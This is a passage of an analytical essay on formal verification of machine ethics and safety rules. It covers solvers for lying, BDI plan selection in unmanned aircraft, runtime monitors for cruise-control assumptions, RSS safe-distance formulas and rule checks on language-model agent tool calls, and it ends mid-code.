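| Family's house | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| Cemetery | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Madrid | 0, if he then escapes | −3 | 0, if he then escapes |
| Silence | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If Pablo's beliefs were true, naming Madrid and escaping would be the only choice that harms nobody. Given the actual facts, naming Madrid, staying silent and answering honestly tie for best, so consequentialism 2 permits all three. The honest answer is safe for Ramon only because Pablo is wrong about where Ramon is.

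In the isolated comparison, deontologism forbids every answer, because Pablo expects an honest one to get Ramon killed and the others are lies. But silence violates neither of its rules, so when Pablo can also stay silent, the rules as printed permit only that. Korsgaard also recommends silence to someone facing a murderer who announces his purpose.

Deontologism also treats the two lies identically, although one of them got Ramon killed. Kant would have treated them differently. Icard and colleagues explain that he argued a liar is answerable for the harm that follows, because a speaker controls whether a statement is sincere but not whether it is true. Their rules for deontologism include no counterpart to this argument.

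### Changing one fact

Icard and colleagues test the system with two variants that change the input but not the rules. In one, they add the fact that the Falangists find Madrid credible, and they report that this makes the theories diverge, because consequentialism 1 now favours "Madrid" over "the cemetery".

By their own definitions, however, the change cannot have this effect. Consequentialism 1 uses only Pablo's beliefs, and changing the facts alone cannot alter a belief-relative verdict. Pablo believed all along that Madrid was credible, so the column for his beliefs still favours Madrid, as it did in the original story. The change instead affects consequentialism 2, where "Madrid" followed by an escape rises from −3 to 0 and becomes the only permissible choice. Silence and the honest answer are no longer permissible.

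In the other variant, the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who has a private motive to kill Ramon but is not "a murderer by nature". Pablo tells him that Ramon is at the cemetery. Principialism 1 now forbids the lie, because the friend has not forfeited his right to the truth, but principialism 2 still permits it, because honesty would have worse results.

Formally, the variant only deletes the statement that the questioner is a murderer. The printed rule for killing doesn't use that statement, so the friend is exactly as dangerous to Ramon as the Falangists were, and the verdict changes only because the label is gone. A programmer who thought that planning to kill Ramon was enough to make someone a murderer would have kept the label, and principialism 1 would have permitted the lie. Constant's critics would want to know who has a right to the truth, and the programmer decides this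 before the solver starts.

### Bluffing, joking and being believed

Pablo's list cannot record that he is unsure. If a statement is not on the list, the system treats him as believing it is false. If he had no idea where Ramon was and named the cemetery just to end the interrogation, the system would classify his answer as dishonest, and deontologism would forbid it.

van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, a paper on the logic of lying, distinguishes three cases. A speaker who says that p is truthful if she believes p, is lying if she believes that p is false, and is bluffing if she believes neither. On these definitions, a Pablo who is guessing is bluffing, and a norm that forbids only lying does not apply to him. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot represent this case.

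Neither system represents an intention to deceive. Van Ditmarsch begins with a definition that includes this intention but then leaves the intention out, and Icard and colleagues use a mismatch between what an agent believes and what it states as a substitute. As a result, the system of Icard and colleagues would count a joke as dishonest if a programmer entered it as an ordinary assertion, whereas Singh took care to distinguish jokes from lies.

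Van Ditmarsch models the listener's beliefs, which affect whether a lie works. One type of listener believes everything she is told, even if it contradicts what she already believes. Another rejects anything that contradicts her beliefs, and a third gives up her old belief and accepts the new one. The system of Icard and colleagues represents the listener only as a list of places he would find credible.

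A riddle that van Ditmarsch discusses shows what such a list leaves out. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered number, and both know the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number. Bill does not know hers either, since it could be 2 or 4, but he lies and says that he does. Anne reasons that he could know it only if he had 1. Her number would then have to be 0 or 2, and her first statement would have ruled out 0, because with 0 she would have known his number. She therefore announces, wrongly, that she knows his number. Bill can now work out that she has 2, because with 4 she would have realized he was lying, so his claim to know her number has become true.

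Pablo's second lie is true by coincidence, but Bill's becomes true because Anne believes it and he can reason about what she believes. Representing Bill's case requires modelling beliefs about other people's beliefs, which Icard and colleagues leave for later work.

### An aircraft that ranks its options

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) verified a program that uses its beliefs to choose what to do. They used a model checker to show that it chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

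The program follows a common design called belief-desire-intention, or BDI. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings. These statements may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are goals, such as avoiding a collision, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A plan specifies what to do when some event occurs, if the program has certain beliefs.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype called Ethan. Ethan normally uses plans that its programmers wrote in advance, which the design assumes are ethical. If no plan applies, or the one it tried has not worked, Ethan requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating. Ethan then chooses a plan using its ethical policy, which ranks the concerns by how serious it is to violate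 them.

One plan is more ethical than another if its most serious violation has a lower rank. If those ranks are equal, Ethan prefers the plan with fewer violations, roughly speaking.

In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft meets another aircraft head-on. The Rules of the Air say to turn right, so it turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan has no other plan that obeys the rules, so it asks the planner, which offers these:

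| Plan | Concerns it risks violating (higher rank = more serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Obey the rule about turning right (2) |
| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Make an emergency landing | Obey the 500-feet rule (2), do not collide with objects on the ground (3), do not collide with aircraft (4) |

Ethan turns left, but the intruder matches the turn. Ethan then returns to base, because an emergency landing risks the same rank-4 violation and two others.

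### What the model checker verified

The model checker explored every case in which the intruder might appear or disappear, and in which each plan might succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each concern. The property for collisions with aircraft is:

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

Here □ means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes", and φ₄ is the concern about colliding with aircraft. The property is that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried risks one. The other three properties have the same form, with longer lists of concerns. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer. Larger checks have taken much longer. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, reports that verifying four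 properties of the group's unmanned aircraft took four days.

These four properties do not quite establish that Ethan chooses the most ethical plan. Suppose a faulty version made an emergency landing before trying to return to base. Its chosen plan would violate the concerns ranked 2, 3 and 4, and the only other untried plan would violate the one ranked 4. All four properties would still hold, because each requires only that the untried plans violate something on a list, and every relevant list includes φ₄. Dennis and colleagues say that "further similar properties" can close this gap.

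The ranking is also an input that someone can get wrong. In another scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. If it continues straight, it may hit a manned aircraft. Runway lights are to its left and a member of staff is to its right. The 2013 paper's text ranks damage to the aircraft itself as 1, airport hardware as 2, people as 3 and manned aircraft as 4. By this ranking, the aircraft should turn left into the lights, and the paper reports that it does.

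The program printed in the same paper has these four ranks in reverse order. If Ethan used the printed ranks with the printed definition, it would continue straight into the manned aircraft, since that would now be a rank-1 violation. This is probably a misprint, but a proof that Ethan obeys its policy would not expose it, because Ethan would be obeying the policy perfectly. The four properties offer some protection because the ranking is written into them by hand, so a version written for the runway from the paper's text would fail with the reversed program.

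### From beliefs to facts

To conclude that Ethan's choice is the best one in fact, we need premises about the planner's labels. In Lean, with a single number for how serious each plan's violations are, the argument looks like this:

```
theorem best_in_fact {Plan : Type} (Available : Plan → Prop)
    (believed actual : Plan → Nat) (chosen : Plan)
    (checked : ∀ q, Available q → believed chosen ≤ believed q)
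    (no_understating : actual chosen ≤ believed chosen)
    (no_overstating  : ∀ q, Available q → believed q ≤ actual q) :
    ∀ q, Available q → actual chosen ≤ actual q :=
  fun q h => Nat.le_trans no_understating
    (Nat.le_trans (checked q h) (no_overstating q h))
```

The model checker can establish only the line labelled `checked`. The next two lines are background premises about the world, and they rule out opposite errors.

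If a glider is flying to the left of the aircraft and the planner has no information about it, the planner understates the danger of turning left, and Ethan turns left and hits it. Overstating danger is also harmful. If the planner wrongly reports that returning to base would endanger people on the ground, Ethan may choose an emergency landing that endangers them more. Making the planner more cautious therefore doesn't make Ethan's choices safe.

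The theorem also compares only the available plans. If the planner never generates a plan to slow down, Ethan can choose the best plan on the list and still miss a much better one.

None of these errors could arise in the 2013 prototype because the researchers wrote the planner's answers themselves. Similar simplifications are common. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics and found that the case studies either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or had an "oracle" supply the information. One of these systems, a governor for autonomous weapons, was designed to veto any attack that would violate the laws of war. Its creators called it "a major assumption" that the weapon could accurately tell targets from non-targets despite the fog of war.

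A BDI program's choices are much easier to verify than air traffic, which is the main reason to prove something about the program rather than the aircraft itself. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's high-level decisions to such a program for this reason. The model checker also works on the code that will run, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, so nobody has to trust that a separate model matches it.

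Recorded beliefs are also useful after something has gone wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and abandons the route to one waypoint because it believes there is an obstacle. An operator who asks why can be told of this belief, and perhaps shown a picture of the supposed obstacle. If there was no obstacle, the decision was still correct given the belief, and the fault lies with the sensors or the software that interprets them.

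A property about an agent's beliefs can hold even when the agent fails at its task. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of verifying that an agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A rover with a faulty map could satisfy this property while stuck in a corridor.

The qualification about beliefs tends to be left out. The 2013 paper concluded that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The abstract of the 2016 paper added "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, summarizes the work as establishing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy", without mentioning the agent's beliefs.

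### A house that would not evacuate

The condition about the policy matters just as much. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an earlier check of a robot that ranked its options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The model checker confirmed that the robot broke the third law only when every other option broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher note that this did not show that anyone affected by the robot would agree with the ranking.

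Dennis and Fisher argue that having those people approve the rules in advance does not solve the problem. Their example is a smart home that they programmed to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. The principle permits some acts with bad side effects but forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one.

There is a fire at night. The home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they can leave only if they can see. The programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. People need the lights to get to safety, so having the lights on is a bad effect that serves as a means to a good one. The principle forbids this, so the home does not evacuate people.

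The program applied the principle correctly. Each input looks reasonable, and a resident who read them would probably have approved them. The developers had not realized what the inputs implied, and for a time could not agree how to fix the problem. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on, which would make the cost a side effect of saving people instead of a means to it.

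This change would also remove a second obstacle. The principle forbids intending a bad effect, and the printed example lists "the lights are on" as both intended and bad. If only the electricity use is bad, and nobody intends it, the example no longer violates that rule.

Dennis and Fisher recommend verifying specific scenarios as well as obedience to the policy. For the house, this meant trying to verify that it would always evacuate in a fire, by day or by night. Such a property is defined without reference to double effect, so checking it can reveal that the principle, or the way someone encoded it, has an unacceptable result.

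### Using one assumption for two purposes

Checking scenarios does not help with false assumptions about the world. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to catch some of these while the system is running, in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. Developers write down their assumptions about the environment once, then use this description in the model check and also turn it into a runtime monitor, a program that watches the real system and reports when an assumption fails.

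Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a cruise control agent that receives up to four pieces of information: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. Without any assumptions, the model checker has to consider all 16 combinations. They assume that drivers accelerate only when it is safe, and that they never accelerate and brake at the same time. This leaves 10 combinations, eight in which the driver is not accelerating and two in which the driver accelerates safely without braking.

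They wanted to verify that once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, it will from then on always either be braking or eventually believe that it is safe again. With the original program, the assumptions merely saved time:

| Environment model | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assumptions, written by hand | 949 | 18 min 55 s |
| No assumptions, generated from the written description | 949 | 20 min 4 s |
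| Both assumptions about drivers | 355 | 4 min 45 s |

The original program braked in unsafe conditions even if the driver was accelerating. Many people think that a car should not override its driver, so Ferrando and colleagues wrote a second version that obeyed the accelerator. A driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents this version from ever braking, so the property holds only under the assumptions, and the guarantee now depends on how people drive.

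To see how the monitor works, imagine a driver who is catching up with a lorry:

| What the agent perceives | What the car does | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Cruises | Nothing |
| Safe, driver accelerating | Accelerates | Nothing |
| Driver accelerating | Accelerates | The driver has accelerated in unsafe conditions |

In the last row, "safe" has disappeared because the gap is too small, but the driver is still pressing the accelerator. This combination is not among the 10 the model checker considered, so the proof no longer covers the car. When Ferrando and colleagues ran the second version in a motorway simulator, they could make it crash in this way, and the monitor logged an error that identified the broken assumption.

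The right response depends on when the violation occurs. During testing, the developers can remove the assumption and run the model checker again. The property will then fail for the second version, so they must either let the car override the driver or settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the car brakes in unsafe conditions unless the driver is accelerating. Once the car is on the road, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system. Handing control to the driver would not help much here, because the driver is the one accelerating. A failsafe would have to brake, which the second version was written to avoid.

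The environment description uses trace expressions, a notation for the sequences of events that may occur. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), a longer account of the method, explains that trace expressions can describe patterns that the usual temporal logic cannot, such as any number of events of one type followed by exactly as many of another. Translating this notation into the environment model could introduce errors, and Ferrando and colleagues had not yet shown that the generated models faithfully express the original descriptions.

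### What a monitor misses

The monitor in the cruise control example receives the same information as the agent. If the road is icy but the sensors still report that it is safe to accelerate, the monitor classifies the driver as accelerating in safe conditions and reports nothing. It can reveal that an assumption about drivers has failed, but not that the sensors' "safe" report is false. Detecting that would require separate evidence, such as a reading from a different type of sensor.

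Missing information causes a similar problem. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) points out that a standard monitor cannot distinguish an event that did not happen from one it did not observe. If the brake pedal's sensor fails, a driver who presses both pedals appears only to be accelerating, and the monitor again reports nothing.

No monitor can check some properties, because they concern an unlimited future. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which a monitor answers "true", "false" or "not yet known". For the cruise control property, the answer is always "not yet known". A car that has gone a long time without braking might still come to believe that it is safe, and a car that has behaved well so far might still fail later. A monitor can therefore check the assumption about drivers,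 which can be shown false at a single moment, but not the property it was meant to support. Engineers could make the property checkable by adding a deadline, such as requiring the car to brake within half a second.

The monitor is also a program and may contain mistakes. According to the same paper, most monitors in use are unverified. The paper's own monitor, which looks for conflicts between language-model agents that share data, has a machine-checked proof that it reports all and only the conflicts in its specification.

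Even a perfect monitor would be awkward to use with assumptions that are only usually true. For example, a single violation does not refute the assumption that drivers hardly ever accelerate in unsafe conditions. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) extends the notation to probabilities, which suits such assumptions. The model check would then have to establish a probability too, since a rare violation can still cause a crash.

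Other people's beliefs are the hardest thing to monitor because they are not events and no sensor can detect them. A BDI program's beliefs are accessible only because its designers chose to store them as explicit statements. A designer who cannot inspect another program faces the same difficulty. FIPA-ACL, a standard for messages between programs, requires the sender of an assertion to believe it. Icard and colleagues explain that an outsider cannot verify this, so some later proposals replaced beliefs with public commitments. A monitor can check whether a program that asserted "the runway is clear" later asserted the opposite, but not whether it believed either statement.

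For the proofs about lying and promising, this means that the most important premise can't be monitored. A complete record of what everyone said would show how many promises were false, but not whether lenders believed them. Whether they lent money is some evidence of belief, but as Sesardić pointed out, a lender who trusts nobody may still lend if she can go to court.

The cruise control example also has an unstated premise of this kind. Drivers are likely to avoid accelerating in unsafe conditions only if they believe that the car will not brake for them. A driver used to the original version, which did brake for him, may keep his foot on the accelerator in the second version because he expects it to brake too. The monitor would record that he accelerated in unsafe conditions, just as it would for a reckless driver. Telling him about the change might prevent the next crash, whereas better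 sensors would not.

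## Keeping a safe distance in traffic

The cruise control agent in the last example was told when it was safe to accelerate, but somebody still has to define "safe". The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a car following another to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. It does not specify that distance in metres.

Engineers have written the duty to keep a safe distance as formulas, and have used theorem provers to show that a car obeying them will not hit the car in front. The premises most open to doubt are the assumed values for how hard each car brakes.

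### Turning the duty into a formula

In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff used Isabelle/HOL to formalize the duty to keep a safe distance. They took it to mean that the follower must avoid a collision if the leader brakes to an emergency stop. This interpretation leaves out other sudden stops, such as when the leader hits a fallen tree, so they had already made a choice about what the law covers.

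In their model, a car brakes at a constant rate and then stands still. A car that brakes at b m/s² from a speed of v m/s travels v²/2b metres before it stops. The follower starts braking at the same moment as the leader, because the model assumes that an autonomous car reacts almost instantly. The outcome depends on where the follower would come to rest:

- If it would stop short of the leader's starting position, there is no collision.
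- If it would stop level with the leader's final position or beyond it, there is a collision.
- If it would stop somewhere between the two, there is a collision only if it catches up with the leader while both are still moving.

Rizaldi and colleagues derived a program from these cases and proved that it returns "safe" exactly when the model contains no collision. An earlier proof about adaptive cruise control had used one of the resulting distances as an axiom, which Rizaldi and colleagues proved.

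The Isabelle theory lists five assumptions: neither car has a negative speed (two assumptions), both cars decelerate (two more), and the follower starts behind the leader. These are uncontroversial for two braking cars on a motorway. The doubtful premises are the two deceleration figures that a user enters.

### The minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a broader model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. RSS interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its aim is that a self-driving car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop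 them from hitting it.

For following distance, RSS allows for a response time, and assumes that the follower may still be speeding up during it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at up to 3 m/s² in that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The worst case goes like this:

1. During the response time, the follower travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s.
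2. Braking from 21.5 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 21.5²/8 = 57.8 m, so the follower needs 68.2 m in all.
3. The leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.
4. The follower can use those 25 m as well, so the gap must be at least 68.2 − 25 = 43.2 m.

In general, with v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, a for the follower's greatest acceleration, b for its weakest braking and B for the leader's hardest braking, the minimum gap is:

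d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If this comes out negative, the minimum is zero.

The formula covers one emergency stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction. A follower that starts at a safe distance can hit the leader only after the gap has shrunk to the minimum safe distance. It must then respond as described, and the formula guarantees that it either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again.

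Their proof was on paper, whereas *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for movement along a lane. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It also compiles the model into Python, so that researchers can compare it with a driving simulator and check any crash they find against the formal model.

### Three correct proofs, three distances

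The model of Rizaldi and colleagues has no response time. Rizaldi and Immler (2026) add one in the Isabelle files that accompany the paper, but their follower holds a constant speed until it brakes. The three models give different answers for the same two cars:

| Premise about the follower's response | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| It brakes at once | 25 m |
| It keeps a constant speed for 0.5 s, then brakes | 35 m |
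| It accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.5 s, then brakes | 43.2 m |

A car that keeps a gap of 35 m and is accelerating when the car ahead brakes hits that car at 8.1 m/s (29 km/h).

*SanDRA* (2025) uses Germany's version of the safe-distance rule, which includes a reaction time, to check driving decisions proposed by a language model. It puts the rule in the verifier instead of the prompt because a language model might misinterpret it. This removes one source of error, but the result still depends on the safe-distance threshold chosen as a premise.

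### A condition missing from the lemma

The RSS calculation compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the follower brakes less hard than the leader, because once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this condition in their proof but omit it from the lemma that states the formula.

Without the condition, the lemma is false. Suppose a car at 20 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 10 m/s. The car responds instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², while the lorry can brake at only 2 m/s². Each needs 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car takes 10/(8 − 2) = 1.67 s to slow to the lorry's speed and closes 8.3 m on it in that time, so the minimum gap needed to avoid a collision is 8.3 m.

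Koopman, Osyk and Weast noticed the problem while modelling the formula and published a corrected version in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Rizaldi and colleagues had already covered it in 2016 as their third case. A proof assistant would have caught the omission, as it would have caught the slip in Olson's hand-written proof about false promising.

The omission matters little if developers assume that any vehicle ahead may brake very hard, but it matters more if they try to shorten the gap behind vehicles known to have weak brakes.

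### Physics, convention and policy

The laws of motion in the formula are not in doubt. The inputs are of several kinds:

| Input | Value in the example | Kind | How to find out if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current gap and speeds | 20 m/s each | Measurement | Compare the sensors with better instruments |
| Response time | 0.5 s | Fact about the follower | Time the car's reactions |
| Acceleration during the response | At most 3 m/s² | Design choice | Inspect and test the follower's software |
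| Follower's braking | At least 4 m/s² | Physics of brakes, tyres and road | Test the brakes on that surface |
| Leader's braking | At most 8 m/s² | Convention and policy | Record how hard real drivers brake |

The last input, an assumed limit on how hard the leader will brake, is the strangest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the leader may be physically able to brake harder than this, in which case the proof fails. They defend the limit as a "reasonable" assumption of the kind human drivers make, and want regulators to set it.

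What counts as reasonable depends partly on convention. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expresses parts of RSS in deontic logic, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Drivers generally expect the car in front not to brake violently without reason, but the follower also needs protection when the leader has a good reason. A driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child breaks no convention, and her car stops just as quickly as if she had braked without reason. Convention can make such hard braking rarer, but it cannot justify a limit of 8 m/s².

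Choosing the limit is therefore a policy decision about how much risk to accept in return for shorter gaps. It also affects who is blamed for a crash, because in RSS a driver is responsible if he failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation. A follower that kept 43.2 m and responded properly would not be responsible for hitting the woman who braked for the child, so by definition it would not have broken the norm "do not cause a crash".

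*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) makes the same division for junctions. It splits the safety claim into two parts, first that there is no collision if all vehicles obey the RSS rules, and second that all vehicles do obey them. The paper proves the first part. The second includes everything about how the vehicles work internally, as well as rules for other road users such as pedestrians. The paper keeps those rules very mild.

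### What a wrong number costs

Because the assumptions are numerical, anyone can change one and recalculate. The last column below shows what happens if the follower keeps the original 43.2 m and the changed assumption is the true one:

| What is actually true | Gap needed | Speed at impact with a 43.2 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | 43.2 m | No collision |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
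| Follower manages only 3 m/s² | 62.4 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| Follower takes 1 s to respond | 62.6 m | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) |
| Leader stops dead | 68.2 m | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |

The second and third rows both involve an error of 25%, but overestimating the follower's brakes adds 19.3 m to the required gap, while underestimating the leader's adds only 5 m. The leader's braking can never add more than 25 m, because at worst the leader stops instantly. The follower's braking has no such limit. A follower that can brake at only 0.5 m/s², as on ice, needs a gap of about 448 m.

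A developer could drop the premise about other drivers' braking and assume that any car ahead may stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic. In the example, if every car is 4.5 m long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane can carry about 1,510 cars an hour with the premise (a gap of 43.2 m) and about 990 without it (a gap of 68.2 m). Whether dropping the premise justifies losing a third of the road's capacity is a political question.

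### Writing the assumptions down

In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a range of common driving scenarios, including pedestrians, cyclists and both human-driven and automated vehicles. The assumptions concern how these road users move, so a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake is the sort of thing a developer would have to consider.

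According to IEEE (2024), a separate recommended practice covers how to find values that suit the scenario, update them as it unfolds, and validate the choice by analysing how the safety model behaves with them. The IEEE working group warns that following the practice "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". An amendment to the standard itself, IEEE 2846a, followed in 2025.

Once a developer writes down "the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s²", a regulator or a rival manufacturer can challenge the number. Analysing the model's output can also show that a value makes the car drive too cautiously or follow too closely. To learn how often real drivers brake harder than that value, somebody has to measure their braking.

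### What motorway data show

Rizaldi and colleagues ran their checker on records from US Highway 101, which give the position and speed of every identified vehicle on a 640 m stretch every tenth of a second for 45 minutes. Of 3,915,006 data points, 99.74% were safe. The remaining 0.26% amount to about 17 minutes out of 109 hours of combined driving time. When they allowed for measurement errors, the share the checker could confirm as safe fell to between 99.05% and 90.92%, depending on the size of the error. Some of the rest may also have been safe, because the checker returns no result when the data are too imprecise.

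The test behind these figures was lenient because it assumed no response time. Under that assumption, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes need no gap, so a car 1 m behind another at 20 m/s passes. A human driver who takes 1 s to respond would need 20 m. Rizaldi and colleagues do note that their result treats the vehicles as autonomous.

The data also cannot show how often the premises about braking fail, because they do not include the vehicles' maximum deceleration. Rizaldi and colleagues estimated it from typical tyre friction on a dry road, which gave 7.84 m/s² for cars, 7.35 m/s² for motorcycles and 6.86 m/s² for lorries and buses. A typical figure is a poor choice for the hardest braking the vehicle in front might do because, as Koopman and colleagues point out, some tyres grip better and owners can fit better brakes.

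A direct test would record the hardest braking of many vehicles and count how often it exceeds the assumed limit. This would take a lot of data, for a reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give when they argue that nobody can establish a self-driving car's safety just by driving it. A car that crashes once in N hours on average has about a 37% chance of completing N hours without a crash. To show that fatal accidents happen less than once in a billion hours, a company would have to drive some 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software.

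The same argument applies to the proof's own premise that the driver ahead won't brake harder than a set limit, since N hours without a violation is weak evidence that violations happen less than once in N hours. The premise is still easier to test than the whole car. Recordings of any traffic count as evidence, and a change to the following car's software doesn't make them obsolete unless it changes how people drive in front of that car. A higher failure rate may also be tolerable for the premise than for the whole car, because hard braking causes a crash only when the following car is close to the minimum gap.

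### Slopes, bends and ice

Koopman and colleagues accept the RSS formula, with their correction, but doubt that a car can determine the values to put into it. Their main concern is braking, which depends on the road as much as on the car.

Gravity reduces a vehicle's braking deceleration downhill, by about 1 m/s² on a slope that falls 1 m for every 10 m of road. If the follower in the example brakes at 4 m/s² on the level, it manages about 3 m/s² on this slope. The leader loses the same amount, and the gap has to grow from 43.2 m to about 58 m. The greatest deceleration that tyres allow on a descent at angle θ is g(μ cos θ − sin θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. If the same slope is icy, with μ = 0.1, this is roughly zero, so no following distance is long enough.

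Cornering uses up grip too. Taking a bend with a radius of 100 m at 20 m/s takes a sideways acceleration of 20²/100 = 4 m/s². If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total, only √(5² − 4²) = 3 m/s² is left when braking begins. A car that reached its promised braking rate in a test on a straight road could fall short of it in the bend.

The road surface may also differ between the two cars. The leader may brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the follower's wheels, slightly to one side, are on ice. Koopman and colleagues also list events that violate the assumptions: a boulder stops the leader, the follower's brakes overheat, or the leader swerves and reveals a much slower vehicle close ahead.

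Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly address this by allowing different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, but choosing between them is difficult. A single set of values for all conditions would have to be based on the worst conditions, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate the resulting kilometre-long gaps on a warm summer day. They also reject using probability distributions in the formula, because the result would no longer be a proof of safety.

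Their proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small segments, such as "flat, dry road" or "steep, icy hill", each with its own limits on braking. (Weast worked for Intel, which funded the research and used RSS in its test fleet.) Within a segment, the proof holds for the worst values in that segment. The car estimates which segment it is in, and switches when the evidence changes. For two cars at 25 m/s, with a leader that brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), they calculate these gaps:

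| Follower's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4–0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695.3 m |

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". To some extent it is, because it replaces the premise that the brakes deliver at least 0.4 g with the premise that the car is in the segment where they do. If the car keeps a 70.3 m gap but is on ice, where it can brake at only 0.05 g, it hits the stationary leader at almost 25 m/s, about its speed before either car braked.

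But the new premise is easier to investigate. Engineers can test the worst case of each segment on a real road, and the car can look for signs that it has chosen the wrong segment, for example by trying its brakes from time to time. It can also switch to an "ice" segment as a precaution when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. None of this helps if the surface changes during an emergency stop, because the car has already chosen its following distance.

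A car whose braking ability is uncertain can also slow down. Koopman and colleagues suggest that early vehicles might stay below 20 km/h in many conditions and go faster only where engineers have validated the assumptions. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at lower speeds the premise about braking can be much weaker. If both cars in the original example drove at 10 m/s instead of 20, a gap of 43.2 m would be enough even if the follower could brake at only about 1.5 m/s².

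## Written rules enforced on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking, and other software carries them out. Each action is a tool call, which names a function and its inputs. Companies usually put their rules for the agent in the model's instructions, but the model can fail to follow them. Several research groups instead translate the rules into logic and check each tool call before it runs.

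The logical check is the most reliable part of these systems. Most of the risk lies in the earlier steps, where a language model translates the rule into a formula or a classifier decides whether a file contains customer data. If either makes a mistake, the checker can enforce its formula correctly and still let customer data leave the company.

### One rule, from text to tool call

Take the rule "do not send customer data outside the company". A first translation is:

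∀c (Sends(c) ∧ CustomerData(c) → ¬Outside(c))

In words, if a tool call sends customer data, the recipient is not outside the company. A checker cannot evaluate this directly, because it has no access to where a recipient really works or what a file really contains. It relies on a label from a classifier and a list of company addresses, and allows a call only if the content has no "customer data" label or the recipient is on the list. In Lean, the argument that this is enough looks like this:

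```
theorem no_leak {Call : Type}
    (Sends CustomerData Outside Labelled Listed : Call → Prop)
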